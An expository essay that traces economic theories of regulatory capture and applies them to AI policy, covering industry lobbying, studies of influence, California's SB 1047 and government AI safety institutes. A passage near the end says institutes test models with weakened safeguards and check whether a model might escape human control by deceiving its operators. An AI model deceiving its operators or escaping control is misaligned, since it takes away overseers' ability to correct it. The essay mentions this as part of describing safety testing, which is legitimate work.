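The legal scholar Richard Posner noticed early on that regulators often do things the industry opposes, such as making railways run passenger trains on routes the companies wanted to abandon. In *Theories of Economic Regulation* (1974), he judged the economists' version of capture the most promising theory available, but found significant weaknesses in both the theory and the research behind it.

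Peltzman (1976), in *Toward a More General Theory of Regulation*, rebuilt the theory to allow for such cases. Sam Peltzman, another Chicago economist, assumed that a regulator wants as much political support as possible. Support, M, depends on the price that customers pay, p, and on the industry's profit, π. Customers dislike a higher price and producers like a higher profit. Profit itself depends on the price, so π = f(p). Write M_p for the change in support when the price rises slightly (a negative number) and M_π for the change when profit rises slightly. The regulator does best at the price where

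f'(p) = −M_p / M_π

The left-hand side is the extra profit from a slightly higher price, and the right-hand side is the extra profit needed to offset customers' annoyance. Since the right-hand side is positive, profit must still be rising when the regulator stops raising the price. The price therefore ends up below the monopoly level, but above the competitive level if producers' support matters enough to the regulator.

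An example makes this easier to see. Suppose that customers buy Q = 100 − p units and each unit costs 20 to make. Profit is then (p − 20)(100 − p). Customers' gain from buying, which economists call consumer surplus, is (100 − p)²/2. Let support equal w times profit plus consumer surplus, so that w measures how much more a dollar counts politically when a producer receives it. Peltzman's condition becomes 120 − 2p = (100 − p)/w, and the chosen price is

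p = (120w − 100) / (2w − 1)

| Weight on profit (w) | Price | Profit | Consumer surplus |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20 | 0 | 3,200 |
| 2 | 46.7 | 1,422 | 1,422 |
| 5 | 55.6 | 1,580 | 988 |
| Monopoly | 60 | 1,600 | 800 |

Even a regulator who counts producers five times as heavily as customers (w = 5) sets a price below the monopoly price of 60, because the first price cuts cost the industry very little. Going from 60 to 59 reduces its profit by 1 and saves customers 40.5. At the price this regulator chooses, the industry still keeps almost 99 per cent of the monopoly profit, so a regulator can make real concessions to the public while serving the industry very well.

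Peltzman also drew conclusions about which industries governments regulate. With w = 2, regulating a competitive industry raises support by 1,067, regulating a monopoly raises it by 267, and regulating an industry that already charges 45 raises it by only about 4. This might explain why governments regulated both natural monopolies such as railways and competitive trades such as taxis, and paid less attention to industries in between. Peltzman admitted that it doesn't explain why they left so many competitive shops and factories unregulated.

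Peltzman answered Posner that a regulator also chooses among customers, and tends to spread the cost of serving expensive ones over everybody. He checked this against air fares in 29 pairs of cities. Long flights cost less per mile than short ones, but in 1968 fares reflected only about a third of that saving, as if the rest had gone to hold down fares on shorter routes. By 1974 the pattern had disappeared, because the Civil Aeronautics Board had decided to base fares on costs. Peltzman wrote, "I will not pretend that my model offers any insight" into that change. Two years after his paper, Congress voted to deregulate the airlines.

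### When the regulator sets a safety rule

Many regulators decide how strict a safety rule should be but don't set prices. Peltzman's method still works in these cases, but firms' interests can conflict. Every firm in an industry benefits from a higher price, up to the monopoly level, whereas a stricter rule can help some firms and ruin others.

Suppose a rule of strictness s brings the public benefits worth 20s and costs the industry s². Support is again w times profit plus the public's gain, so the regulator chooses s = 10/w. If the regulator counts everyone equally (w = 1), strictness is 10. It falls to 5 when w = 2 and to 2 when w = 5. The industry's influence makes the rule laxer, which is what most people mean by capture.

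Suppose instead that the favoured party is one large company. It pays the s², but smaller rivals can't afford to comply, so profits and savings worth 30s pass to it from them and their customers. The regulator then chooses s = 15 − 5/w, which is still 10 when everyone counts equally but rises to 12.5 when w = 2 and to 14 when w = 5. The same kind of influence now makes the rule too strict. The strictness of a rule is therefore not enough to show whether an industry has captured the regulator, because the effect of capture also depends on which firms can bear the cost.

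Such costs often fall unevenly. Conversable Economist's *Peltzman on Stigler on Regulation* (2022) reports two of Peltzman's later examples. A large established company can bear the expense of proving to the Food and Drug Administration that a new medicine is safe and effective far more easily than a small innovator can. The Dodd-Frank Act of 2010 was meant to make banks safer, but its costs drove many smaller banks out of business. Neither example shows that the big firms asked for the rules, and patients may well be better off with the drug tests despite the lost competition.

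### A firm that profits from the agency's silence

Stigler and Peltzman wrote as if everyone in politics knew an industry's costs. In practice, Congress relies on an agency to find out, and the agency may withhold what it finds. The economists Jean-Jacques Laffont and Jean Tirole modeled this problem in *The Politics of Government Decision Making* (1991), which they first circulated in 1988.

The model has a firm, an agency and Congress. The firm makes something essential, and its technology is either efficient or inefficient. An efficient firm that passes for an inefficient one gets paid for effort it does not have to make, so it profits from hiding its efficiency. The agency sometimes discovers which technology the firm has. It cannot forge evidence, but it can conceal what it finds by claiming to have found nothing.

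Capture is a danger when the firm is efficient and the agency can prove it, because the firm will then reward the agency for staying silent. An inefficient firm has no secret to protect. Laffont and Tirole's 1988 working paper describes cash bribes as possible but uncommon. More often, officials hope for a later job in the industry, become friendly with the people they supervise, or want to avoid public criticism from the company.

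Favours like these cost a firm more than they are worth to an official. Suppose that silence is worth $10 million to the firm, and that it must spend $2 on favours for every $1 they are worth to officials. The firm can then offer officials favours worth at most $5 million to them. Congress can outbid the firm by making the agency at least $5 million better off when it produces the evidence. In general, the reward must be at least R/(1 + λ), where R is the value of silence to the firm and λ is the extra cost of delivering each dollar of favours. Laws against officials taking jobs with companies they have regulated raise λ, which lowers the reward Congress must offer.

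Since rewards cost money, Congress should also reduce R by offering a firm that appears inefficient a contract closer to simple repayment of its costs. An efficient firm then gains less by pretending to be inefficient, but a genuinely inefficient firm has less reason to economise, and customers pay more. If the public can manage without the product, Congress can instead refuse to let an inefficient firm operate at all, so that nobody gains by imitating one.

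The model also implies, unexpectedly, that some groups affected by an agency's decisions cannot influence it. Laffont and Tirole considered people living near a polluting plant. If the firm could install equipment to clean up, its neighbours would want the agency to reveal what it knows, because Congress would then order more cleaning. But a corrupt agency in this model can only offer to withhold information, so the neighbours have no reason to bribe it. (Where pollution simply rises with output, secrecy leads to lower output, and both the neighbours and the firm benefit from the secrecy.) Most safety rules resemble the clean-up case, so the people they protect are at a disadvantage in influencing the agency.

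All this assumes that Congress wants what is best for the public, which Laffont and Tirole called an oversimplification. If legislators owed their seats to the industry, as in Stigler's theory, they would have little reason to reward an agency for embarrassing it.

### Bootleggers and Baptists

In 1976 the economist Bruce Yandle joined a federal office that reviewed proposed regulations. He expected to teach regulators economics and to please companies by getting rid of expensive rules. But many regulators already knew quite a lot of economics, and some companies were afraid that he would get rid of the rules. In *Bootleggers and Baptists* (1983), Yandle explained what he had seen by comparing it to laws that close bars on Sundays. Baptists campaign for these laws because they disapprove of drinking. Bootleggers, who sell alcohol illegally, support them because their legal competitors have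 to close.

The Baptists give politicians a reason that they can defend in public, while people who expect to profit have the money and the motive to organise. The two groups don't have to coordinate or even like each other. The best-known American case is the scrubber rule of 1977, which both environmentalists and producers of high-sulphur coal supported. *Bootleggers & Baptists* (2018), a later article with the same title, applies the theory to several administrations and finds the pattern in all of them, but it also finds that the moral arguments that succeed vary a great deal from one administration to the next.

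Yandle also offered a reason why such rules are often clumsy. Regulators made petrochemical plants cut emissions by the same percentage at every chimney, although one target for the whole plant would have achieved as much for far less money. He concluded that regulators chose the uniform rule for their own sake, because it is easy to enforce and leaves them fewer decisions to get wrong.

Stigler's theory helps explain why a rule passed, but it isn't useful for judging whether the rule is good. The bootleggers' support for Sunday closing laws doesn't prove that the Baptists were wrong about drink. Almost any worthwhile rule will benefit somebody, so aregulation isn't bad just because a company profits from it, though critics often argue as if it were.

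### Deregulation and rules that industry fought

Soon after Stigler and Peltzman explained why industries acquire regulation, Congress began abolishing it. It deregulated airline fares and routes in 1978, and railways, trucking and much of banking over the next few years. If industries obtained regulation because it was profitable, it is hard to see why politicians took it away.

Peltzman (1989), in *The Economic Theory of Regulation after a Decade of Deregulation*, replied that the theory predicts deregulation wherever regulation no longer benefits the industry. He examined the industries one at a time, and the Brookings summary reports his conclusions. The theory fitted the railways well, since competition from trucks had eroded their gains and they supported deregulation after a wave of bankruptcies in the early 1970s. It also fitted the airlines, which could not compete on fares and so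 added flights until the average plane was only 48 per cent full, down from 63 per cent in the 1950s. Banks suffered when interest rates rose and the legal ceilings on rates stopped them from competing for deposits.

Trucking deregulation did not fit the theory, because unionised drivers were earning over 30 per cent more than they would have without regulation, and that premium was still growing when Congress deregulated the industry. Long-distance telephone calls fitted the older theory better, because microwave transmission had made competition possible and so removed the original reason for regulating a monopoly.

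Roger Noll and Michael Levine, who discussed the paper, disputed even the cases Peltzman counted as successes for the theory. The railways had been losing money for years before Congress acted, and in their view the benefits of regulation to the airlines had been rising. This is a serious problem for Peltzman's defence, because the prediction that regulation ends when it stops benefiting the industry is testable only if economists can agree on whether the industry was benefiting. Here two specialists disagreed with Peltzman about the most famous example.

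McDonnell's *What caused airline deregulation* summarises another explanation, by the political scientists Martha Derthick and Paul Quirk, which gives more credit to politicians. They accepted that industries had captured the agencies, but argued that members of Congress used public hearings to expose the protectionism, and that reformers such as the economist Alfred Kahn, who became head of the Civil Aeronautics Board, helped to end it. If they are right, regulatory capture can be undone once enough people are paying attention.

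Gary Becker, also at Chicago, offered a more general reply in 1983. He argued that favours to producers become more wasteful as they grow, and that the waste strengthens the opposition. In the earlier example, raising the price from 20 to 30 takes 750 from customers and gives 700 to producers, so each dollar of profit costs customers $1.07. Raising it from 40 to 50 takes 550 and gives only 300, at a cost of $1.83 per dollar. Opposition to the later increase should therefore be stronger relative to producers' support for it. By the same reasoning, anything that makes a regulation more wasteful, such as half-empty planes, should make it easier to abolish.

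Becker's argument also helps explain the environmental and safety laws of the 1970s, many of which industry fought hard. If a factory's smoke does more harm than it would cost to prevent, the people who breathe it have more to gain from a rule than the owner has to lose. Political pressure can then produce a rule close to the one a public-spirited government would have chosen. Stigler regarded burdensome regulations as exceptions that his theory could still explain, since an industry's opponents can also use the state. Peltzman's explanation is that a regulator gives every organised group something.

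These answers are reasonable, but they replace Stigler's claim that regulation mainly benefits the regulated industry with the much safer claim that regulation reflects the balance of political pressure. A later retrospective in ProMarket lists the original claim first among the five main weaknesses of Stigler's article, because it "overclaims". Conversable Economist describes Peltzman's present version of the theory as less absolutist too. The weaker theory is more believable, but someone who says that an industry has captured its regulator can no longer rely on a general law, and has to show what the industry did and how it harmed the public.

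### Where Lowi and Stigler disagree

Lowi and Stigler both thought that organised producers get too much from government, and both would have recognised a captured agency, but they would have tried to fix it differently. Lowi blamed statutes that don't set out the rules, and wanted legislatures to write them. In Stigler's theory, an industry gets its way because it can offer votes and money, and because the people it harms don't find resistance worth the trouble. Clearer drafting changes neither of those facts. An industry that can obtain a friendly commission can also get a favourable numerical limit written into the statute, and may prefer that because the limit will survive a change of commissioners.

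The history of regulation includes many such numbers. According to Yandle, the London weavers obtained a clause in Magna Carta that required all cloth in the kingdom to match London's dimensions. The import quotas gave each size of refinery its own percentage. The Texas limit of 7,000 pounds meets Lowi's test of a clear rule as well as any clean-air standard does, because anyone with a weighbridge and a railway map could have enforced it.

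Stigler thought that criticising the Interstate Commerce Commission for favouring the railways made as much sense as criticising a grocery chain for selling groceries. To get a different commission, he argued, reformers would have to change where its political support came from and stop rewarding commissioners for serving the industry. He also thought that anything that made it easier for citizens to learn about a policy and act on it would help. Laffont and Tirole add two more specific remedies, paying agencies for disclosure and reducing what companies can gain from secrecy.

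Lowi could reply that a precise statute should make a favour to industry somewhat harder to get and much easier to find. Legislators had to vote for a truck weight limit, and a rival could read it, whereas a private settlement under a vague mandate might never become public. Stigler's own theory gives this reply some support, since it treats the effort of becoming informed as one of the main reasons the public loses. But a Texas farmer who found the 7,000-pound limit in the statute book still had to obey it unless he could get enough other farmers to help change it.

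## Evidence of industry influence on AI policy, and what would prove capture

AI companies lobby governments, fund election campaigns and hire former officials. None of this proves that they have captured AI policy, because a company can lobby hard and lose, or win because it had the better argument. *Preventing Regulatory Capture* (Carpenter and Moss, 2014) proposes a standard of proof for claims of capture. Carpenter and Moss had noticed dozens of such claims about agencies after the financial crisis of 2007–2009, many of them plausible but few backed by solid evidence.

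### Three things to prove

Carpenter and Moss define capture in much the usual way, but add that it must come about "by the intent and action of the industry itself". Someone who alleges it has to do three things:

1. State what the public interest requires, in terms definite enough for someone else to show that they are wrong.
2. Show that policy moved away from that and towards the industry's interest.
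3. Show that the industry deliberately pushed for the move, and pushed effectively enough to have plausibly caused an appreciable part of it.

The first condition does not specify how to measure the public interest. Some people would use what democratic majorities repeatedly vote for, others economists' estimates of welfare, and Carpenter and Moss accept either as long as critics can dispute the result. "AI should be safe" is too vague to dispute, but "No company should release a model that gives a novice substantial help in making a pathogen" is definite enough, because an opponent can argue that the benefits of such a model outweigh the danger or that the help makes no difference.

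People who allege capture most often neglect the third condition. In 1892 Richard Olney, a corporate lawyer who soon became attorney general, advised a railway president not to seek the repeal of the Interstate Commerce Act. He predicted that the commission would come to "take the business and railroad view of things". Scholars have quoted his letter ever since as evidence of capture, but Carpenter and Moss point out that it only records what one interested party expected.

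They make a similar complaint about the cotton dust limit, which the textile industry fought until it lost in 1981. By 1992 the economist Kip Viscusi had noticed that the large firms had paid to comply and no longer wanted the rule changed. He presumed they now valued it as a barrier to newcomers. That may be right, but a rule can also last because the public likes it, or because American institutions make any rule hard to change.

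Stigler had encouraged this kind of reasoning by telling economists to deduce a law's real purpose from its effects. The economist Roger Noll warned that every regulation moves income from some people to others, so a researcher who looks for winners will always find them.

The best-supported American case of regulatory capture is probably the Civil Aeronautics Board. A Justice Department official told senators in 1975 that agencies with broad discretion had generally used it to favour the people they regulated, a complaint close to Lowi's. But even in this case, Carpenter and Moss think nobody has fully proved that the airlines' own actions caused the board's policy.

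A standard this high will miss some real cases, as they admit. Industries rarely keep public records of their attempts to weaken a rule. Courts are badly placed to find the missed cases, according to an article in ProMarket. The article supports Senator Sheldon Whitehouse's proposal to have inspectors general, the internal watchdogs of US agencies, look for capture. Lowi's charge is easier to prove because he objected to private bargains replacing law even where nobody meant harm. An arrangement for overseeing AI can therefore do badly on his four questions even if no company has captured it.

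### Degrees and directions of capture

Carpenter and Moss call capture weak if the regulation still leaves the public better off than no regulation would, and strong if the public would do better to abolish it or start again. In the earlier example of a safety rule, society's gain was highest, at 100, when strictness was 10, but a regulator who counted the industry five times as heavily as the public chose a strictness of 2, for a gain of only 36. The industry's influence destroyed almost two-thirds of the rule's value, but this is still weak capture, because without the rule the gain would have been zero.

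The two labels therefore describe the damage done and are a poor guide to how firmly the industry controls the regulator. They are useful mainly for choosing a remedy. Stigler's followers tended to recommend deregulation wherever they found capture, but in this example deregulation would deprive the public of the remaining 36.

Stigler was mostly concerned with rules that keep competitors out. Carpenter and Moss think that in the more alarming cases of recent decades, firms instead got rules weakened or left unenforced, which they call corrosive capture. In one of their examples, from the years before the financial crisis, two federal banking agencies ruled that state mortgage laws did not bind the banks they supervised. Deregulation can't fix this kind of capture because deregulation is what the industry wanted.

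### Influence through information and culture

An industry can influence a regulator without offering it anything in return. In 2010 the legal scholar Wendy Wagner described one way this happens, which she called information capture. An agency has to consider the comments it receives, so every technical submission takes up staff time, and a company with enough engineers and lawyers can send in more material than its opponents can read or answer. The term also covers an agency that depends on the industry for basic facts. Wagner's firms benefit from supplying too much information, unlike the firm in Laffont and Tirole's model, which benefited when the agency kept quiet about what it knew.

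In a chapter of Carpenter and Moss's book, James Kwak described cultural capture, in which regulators may come to think like the industry because they see themselves as belonging to the same group, admire its people or move in the same social circles. They need not be aware of it. Carpenter and Moss still require all three conditions for cultural capture, so a change in intellectual fashion that suits an industry counts only if firms set out to bring it about. They expect cultural capture to weaken rules more often than it creates barriers, because all firms can agree to argue for lower costs, while a barrier helps some firms and hurts others.

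In a well-known 2006 study of business influence, the political scientists Jason and Susan Yackee compared the proposed and final versions of more than 30 US rules with almost 1,700 comments on them. Agencies tended to change the rules in the way business commenters wanted, but not in the way other groups wanted. Business had more success when it sent a larger share of the comments. This is evidence of a shift linked to industry action, but it doesn't show that the shift harmed the public. A manufacturer might, for example, ask for a change because a deadline is impossible to meet.

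*Honest Brokers in AI Regulation* (Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues, 2026) describes a later study of 854 federal rules from 2017 to 2023, in which about two-thirds of the agencies' references to comments came with no change to the binding text. Agencies often rejected comments from well-resourced groups but cited them anyway, apparently to protect the rule in court. A company's name in the explanation of a rule is therefore poor evidence that the company got what it wanted.

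### Interviews with policy experts

For *How Do AI Companies “Fine-Tune” Policy?*, Wei, Ezell and colleagues (2024) asked specialists how the AI industry influences US policy. They held 17 interviews in January and February 2024 with a current and a former congressional staffer, five researchers, and people from think tanks, advocacy groups and a foundation in the United States and Europe. They did not approach anyone then working for a company that develops general-purpose AI models.

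The interviewees picked the most important channels of influence from a table of possible ones. Agenda-setting, meaning influence over which problems and solutions officials consider at all, came up in 15 of the 17 interviews. Advocacy, such as private meetings and dinners, came up in 13, and influence through academic research in 10. Nine interviews covered companies that withhold or select information, and seven covered influence through the status of technical experts and executives. Only one interviewee mentioned flooding officials with material, the form of information capture that Wagner described.

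Interviewees said company representatives regularly told policymakers that regulation would make the United States lose its race with China. The representatives also liked to argue about engineering details. One interviewee, a former congressional staffer, compared this to debating strategy with the military using the military's own statistics, since the military knows far more of them and can always produce new ones. Another complained that OpenAI had disclosed much less about GPT-4, then its leading model, than about earlier models.

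These are credible accounts from people who had watched the process closely, but the counts show only how many interviews raised a subject, not how much policy changed as a result. The table may also have prompted some of the answers. Wei and colleagues found some of the interviewees partly through referrals, so those interviewees may have had similar opinions.

Most of the interviewees did not think that industry had captured US policy on general-purpose AI, though many worried about its influence. One obstacle to showing capture was Carpenter and Moss's first condition, which requires establishing what the public interest is. The interviewees gave 14 different goals for regulation. Nearly all wanted to prevent harm, but they differed over aims such as innovation, community empowerment and legal certainty. The interviews document industry action, which is part of the third condition, but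 they do not establish a public interest or a shift away from it.

### A hundred news articles

In *Big AI's Regulatory Capture*, Birhane, Angius and colleagues (2026) drew up a list of 27 industry tactics and looked for them in 100 news articles. Twenty-five articles came from a collection that researchers had shared in a private forum, and 75 were Reuters reports from around the time of the final negotiations on the EU's AI Act and the international AI summits in Britain, South Korea and France. The team found 249 instances, and only 11 articles, all from Reuters, contained none.

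Lobbying appeared in 40 per cent of the forum articles and 3 per cent of the Reuters ones, and moves between government and industry appeared in 24 and 5 per cent. The forum set is a poor guide to how common these things are, because people chose its articles for their relevance to the subject. The Reuters set avoids some of that bias, but reporters seldom see lobbyists at work, so its low figure is weak evidence that lobbying is rare.

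The total of 249 also depends on what counts as a mechanism. The list includes hiring former officials and meeting regulators in private, but also promoting a technology without evidence and breaking existing privacy or copyright law. Breaking copyright law is evidence of capture only if the authorities let the company off because of its influence. Applying the list also took a good deal of judgement. Two people read each article separately, and they chose exactly the same mechanisms for 21 articles, some of the same ones for 44 and none of the same ones for 35. They resolved their differences by discussion, but another team might have reached a noticeably different total.

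The claim that regulation stifles innovation appeared in 16 of the 100 articles, and complaints about red tape appeared in 15. In eight articles, governments adopted the industry's framing of an issue alongside appeals to competitiveness. Cultural capture would look like this, but a finance minister who simply wanted economic growth would also talk this way.

Birhane and colleagues use the legal scholar Sidney Shapiro's definition of capture, which is looser than Carpenter's. Shapiro holds that capture occurs when agencies "consistently adopt" policies that the regulated companies favour. He and Carpenter set out their definitions at the same panel discussion, which The Regulatory Review's *When the Rule-Makers Are Captured* (2016) describes. Shapiro's definition is much easier to apply, but under it an agency would count as captured even if the policies the companies favoured were good.

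Even on that definition, Birhane and colleagues say they did not measure how much capture occurs or what effect the mechanisms had. They still urge policymakers to treat capture as an emergency. They may be right, but a count of reported tactics isn't enough to show it. Their articles supply evidence of industry action. The researchers describe the public interest in general terms, as the protection of health, safety and fundamental rights, but they did not test whether companies' actions moved any particular policy away from that interest.

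### The evidence that companies put in writing

Tran and colleagues looked for information capture in public comments, where it should leave a written record. They gathered comments on 40 US government proposals and requests for information about AI. They removed mass campaigns and more than 10,000 very short comments, most of them from individuals, which left 2,664. They then used a language model to extract the sources each comment cited.

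Companies' comments contained less evidence than those of trade associations and universities, the opposite of what we would expect if companies were winning by weight of evidence. In a comment of typical length, companies cited about four sources, trade associations nearly seven, and universities nearly ten. Companies relied mostly on websites, while universities cited research articles about eight times as often as companies did. Trade associations cited legal sources at more than three times the companies' rate, so firms may leave the legal argument to the associations that represent them.

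Companies were no more inclined than other commenters to cite their own work. Just 38 organisations accounted for 55 per cent of all self-citations, and 13 were civil society groups while 10 were businesses. But 64 per cent of companies' self-citations were to papers that had not yet passed peer review, compared with 38.5 per cent for universities. Tran and colleagues treat this difference as a lead for further study because it rests on only 117 citations.

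They conclude that there is little support for the idea that public comments alone give business an information advantage. This is a fair reading of the citations, but Wagner was concerned with volume, which a comparison of comments of equal length leaves out. Businesses were also the largest group of commenters, with 709 comments. In addition, a company that describes its own unpublished test results has nothing to cite, and the agency may have no other way to get those results.

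The study also covers only the comments that agencies received. It describes this one kind of industry action very carefully, but it doesn't examine how the comments affected the final policies, so it can't show that policy shifted or what caused the shift.

### Lobbyists, donations and jobs

Disclosure records give a better idea of the scale of industry lobbying. According to figures cited by Wei and colleagues, the number of US lobbyists working on AI rose by 120 per cent between 2022 and 2023, and industry had hired 85 per cent of those active in 2023. In Brussels, 77 per cent of the meetings on AI that senior members of the European Commission registered that year were with industry. *Anti-Regulatory AI* (Yew and Judge, 2025) reports that the number of companies lobbying on AI in the United States more than doubled between 2022 and 2024.

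These figures show who has access, but "industry" is a broad category. An AI developer and a film studio that wants protection from models trained on its films can both register to lobby on AI, so the totals don't show how much of the effort went into weakening rules.

Motives for election spending can be equally mixed. Birhane and colleagues report that Elon Musk gave $250 million to groups supporting Donald Trump before the 2024 election. Musk owned an AI company, but he also launched rockets for the government and sold cars, so the gift is weak evidence of an attempt to influence AI policy in particular. Other spending has a clearer purpose. By the end of 2025, the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, OpenAI's president Greg Brockman and Meta's chief executive Mark Zuckerberg had put tens of millions of dollars into super PACs, which can spend unlimited sums on elections. The stated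 aim was to promote policies friendly to the AI industry.

Money like this can affect politicians before anyone spends it. In 2023 Andreessen Horowitz announced it would support candidates who shared its views on technology and oppose those who did not. An interviewee in Wei and colleagues' study said many elected officials took this to mean the firm opposed any regulation of general-purpose AI. Carpenter and Moss treat such threats as a separate mechanism from bribery, because a threat may scare an official who wants to serve the public out of trying.

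Movement of staff between government and industry is hard to measure, though examples are easy to find. Birhane and colleagues found ten prominent cases in their articles, six in the United States, three in Britain and one in France. In four of the American and British cases, an official still owned a stake in a company while in office. The French case was probably Cédric O, a former minister for digital affairs who became an adviser to the AI company Mistral and a shareholder in it. Two of Wei and colleagues' interviewees independently mentioned his lobbying for a provision in the EU's AI Act that would have exempted Mistral from some requirements.

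Another interviewee recalled that a top aide to Chuck Schumer, then the Senate majority leader, had gone to work on public policy at Microsoft. Microsoft was later the only company with two representatives at Schumer's first forum on AI. The second place could have been a favour to a former colleague, or it could reflect Microsoft's size and its partnership with OpenAI.

The interviewees disagreed about how much such moves mattered in early 2024. One expected them to become as common as in the defence industry once governments were enforcing AI rules, because a company's survival could then depend on how a single line was interpreted. But governments need people who understand AI, and most of those people have worked for AI companies. The former congressional staffer said that offices with more technical expertise were less likely to propose the most extreme regulations. Industry's views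 might have spread through its former employees, or people who understood the technology might have seen which proposals wouldn't work. To tell which, a researcher would have to compare officials who have similar expertise but different career plans.

### Do safety rules protect the leading companies?

People who agree that AI companies have too much influence often disagree about what the companies want. Metcalf (2025), in *AI Safety and Regulatory Capture*, argues that safety regulation is particularly vulnerable because powerful established companies can exploit it for economic or political advantage. *Law Proofing the Future* (2026) repeats Metcalf's reasons: the technology changes fast, the companies know much more than their regulators, and a few of them hold most of the resources. Lawmakers who recognise their ignorance turn to experts, many of whom work for the dominant companies.

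The R Street Institute, a free-market think tank in Washington, applies Yandle's story about Sunday closing laws to AI. It casts AI safety campaigners as the Baptists, whose sincere warnings justify rules that established companies can exploit. A high fixed cost, such as an expensive licence for every developer, would be enough to favour those companies, much as drug testing and the Dodd-Frank Act favoured large firms.

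There is less evidence that AI companies have sought such rules. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) opposes a central AI regulator partly because of the risk of capture, but concedes that the technology industry has been "remarkably unlikely to lobby for regulatory moats" in recent decades. It describes an equal risk from other interests, including universities, doctors, lawyers and media companies, which might use a regulator to hold back AI that threatens their income.

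Only three of Wei and colleagues' interviewees discussed companies using AI policy against competitors, and two of them doubted it was happening. One thought developers had no reason to defend a market that wasn't yet making them money, which is no longer a good argument now that AI is a large business. The other said legal barriers hardly mattered when training a model could cost a billion dollars. That makes sense for companies trying to build the most advanced models, but it doesn't apply to the many smaller firms that adapt existing ones.

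### Or are weak rules the captured outcome?

Most of the interviewees feared the opposite result, rules that are too weak or missing. Yew and Judge explain how safety work itself might contribute to that through evaluations, the tests that measure what an AI model can do and how dangerous it is. Companies have promised to adopt specified protections if a test shows that a model is dangerous enough. In doing so, they present the tests as rigorous enough to make voluntary promises credible. But they have also told lawmakers that the science of testing is too young to support binding rules.

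Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote in 2024 that the immaturity of the field "is a reason not to legislate too prescriptively, too early". OpenAI had told the US government a year earlier that it should help the science to mature. More research then makes the voluntary system look more respectable, while legislation is still delayed. Yew and Judge argue that even a useful safety measure can help a company to avoid regulation.

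The two positions are in tension, but they do not quite contradict each other. A test can be good enough to prompt extra caution inside a company and still be too unreliable to decide whether the company has broken the law. Whether that excuse is sound depends on the test and on what the law would require. It would be more convincing if the company said how reliable a test would have to become before it accepted a binding rule.

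In Yew and Judge's clearest example of a company getting what it asked for, Google asked the EU in 2021 to leave open-source software, which anyone may use and modify, out of the AI Act. The final law exempts free and open-source AI systems unless they fall into its high-risk or prohibited categories. But independent programmers and non-profit groups also wanted an exemption, so it is unclear whether Google's request caused the change. It is also unclear whether the exemption harms the public, which may benefit from models that anyone can inspect.

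California's Senate Bill 1047 counts against the view that large AI companies want safety rules. The bill would have imposed documentation and review requirements on developers of the most expensive models. The AI Now Institute's *Recasting Regulation as a Barrier to Innovation* reports that governments first accepted the industry's expertise as the basis for AI policy, and that much of the industry then fought even this narrow bill. OpenAI opposed it, while Musk supported it. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in September 2024.

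Opponents of the bill could still claim to be serving the public. Newsom objected that it singled out models by their size and cost, whatever their use, and some researchers with no stake in the large companies had also criticised it. To prove corrosive capture, an accuser would have to show that the bill would have done more good than harm, and that Newsom would probably have signed it if the companies had not tried to influence him. Experts disagreed on the first point, and the evidence about his decision needed to prove the second has not become public.

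### Evidence that would separate the two

The most direct evidence is what companies ask for in private, clause by clause, because the two accounts predict different requests. A company that wants protection from rivals should favour requirements with high fixed costs and resist exemptions for small firms. One that wants weak rules should ask for narrow definitions, delays, voluntary standards and exemptions that cover itself. Wei and colleagues found that companies that supported regulation in public were often much less supportive in private, so public statements are a poor substitute.

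The known private requests mostly fit the second pattern. Wei and colleagues' interviewees described attempts to widen the AI Act's open-source exemption and to raise the amount of computing power at which a model counts as advanced. A higher threshold frees some developers from the rules without burdening others. This is fairly good evidence of what some companies wanted in Europe in 2023, though it comes from a handful of people. Companies may also want different things as their markets mature.

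After a rule takes effect, researchers could measure who bears its cost. If the rule protects the leading companies, compliance should take a larger share of revenue from small developers than from large ones, and fewer new developers should enter the market than in comparable places without the rule. Senate Bill 1047 would probably have had little effect of this kind on start-ups that trained their own models, since it applied only to models that cost more than $100 million to train. Requiring every developer to hold a licence would be much stronger grounds for suspecting capture.

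Proving intent usually takes internal documents. Lawsuits against American tobacco companies made millions of pages public, showing what executives had known about the harms of smoking while they publicly disputed them. Nothing comparable exists for AI. Drafts of a bill are the next best evidence, especially if one contains a lobbyist's proposed wording and the legislator responsible for it can't give another reason for including it.

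Some rules could serve both purposes. The former congressional staffer suggested that large companies might want to turn their existing practices into law, so that they would spend little extra to comply while their competitors had to catch up. Such a rule would require nothing new of the companies whose models are most dangerous, but it could still drive out a small firm that had no safety department. Critics would call the rule too strict or too weak depending on whether they looked only at the small firm or only at the large companies.

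## AI safety institutes: testing without legal authority

The American centre, CAISI, and its British counterpart, UK AISI, have no rules to enforce, so arguments over whether a rule is too strict or too weak don't apply to them. Lowi's and Stigler's theories are also hard to apply, because both wrote about agencies that could issue licences, fix prices and punish people.

### How a test works

The institute and the developer first sign an agreement, often a memorandum of understanding, which records what each side intends to do but usually creates no duty a court would enforce. The developer then gives the institute's staff access to a model. According to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*, developers frequently supply versions with weakened safeguards or none. Safeguards are the training and filters that make a model refuse dangerous requests,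 so testing a model without them shows what it could do for someone who bypassed them.

*Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (2023), from Britain's Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, said government testers would check whether a model could help criminals or weapon-makers, whether it might harm society more widely, how easily people could defeat its safeguards, and whether it might escape human control, for example by deceiving its operators. The paper argued that only governments can run some of these tests, because they require secret knowledge. The American agreements allow for testing in classified settings with experts from other agencies.

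Institute staff tell the company what they have found, which gives it a chance to fix problems before release. Publication is optional. The British technology trade association techUK (2024) reported that UK AISI would keep the details of its methods confidential so that nobody could manipulate the tests, and would publish selected results without proprietary or sensitive material.

The developer still decides whether to release the model, whatever the testers think of it. According to the founding paper, the institute would not designate any system as "safe" and would take no responsibility for release decisions. By contrast, a manufacturer may not sell a new car in the United States that fails a federal safety standard.

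Tests can still be useful. Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026), in *Britain’s AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act*, credit UK AISI with identifying dozens of vulnerabilities by testing models before release. Ministers also drew on its analysis of models such as Anthropic's Mythos when they warned British companies in April to strengthen their defences (WiredGov, *Government issues open letter to business leaders outlining AI cyber threats*, 2026).

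### The American centre and its three names

The Biden administration set up the US AI Safety Institute in 2023 inside the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the part of the Commerce Department that develops measurements and technical standards. Congress has given NIST a general research mandate that includes AI, but it has not passed a law creating the institute or giving it power over developers. OpenAI and Anthropic made their first agreements with it in 2024, according to Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026).

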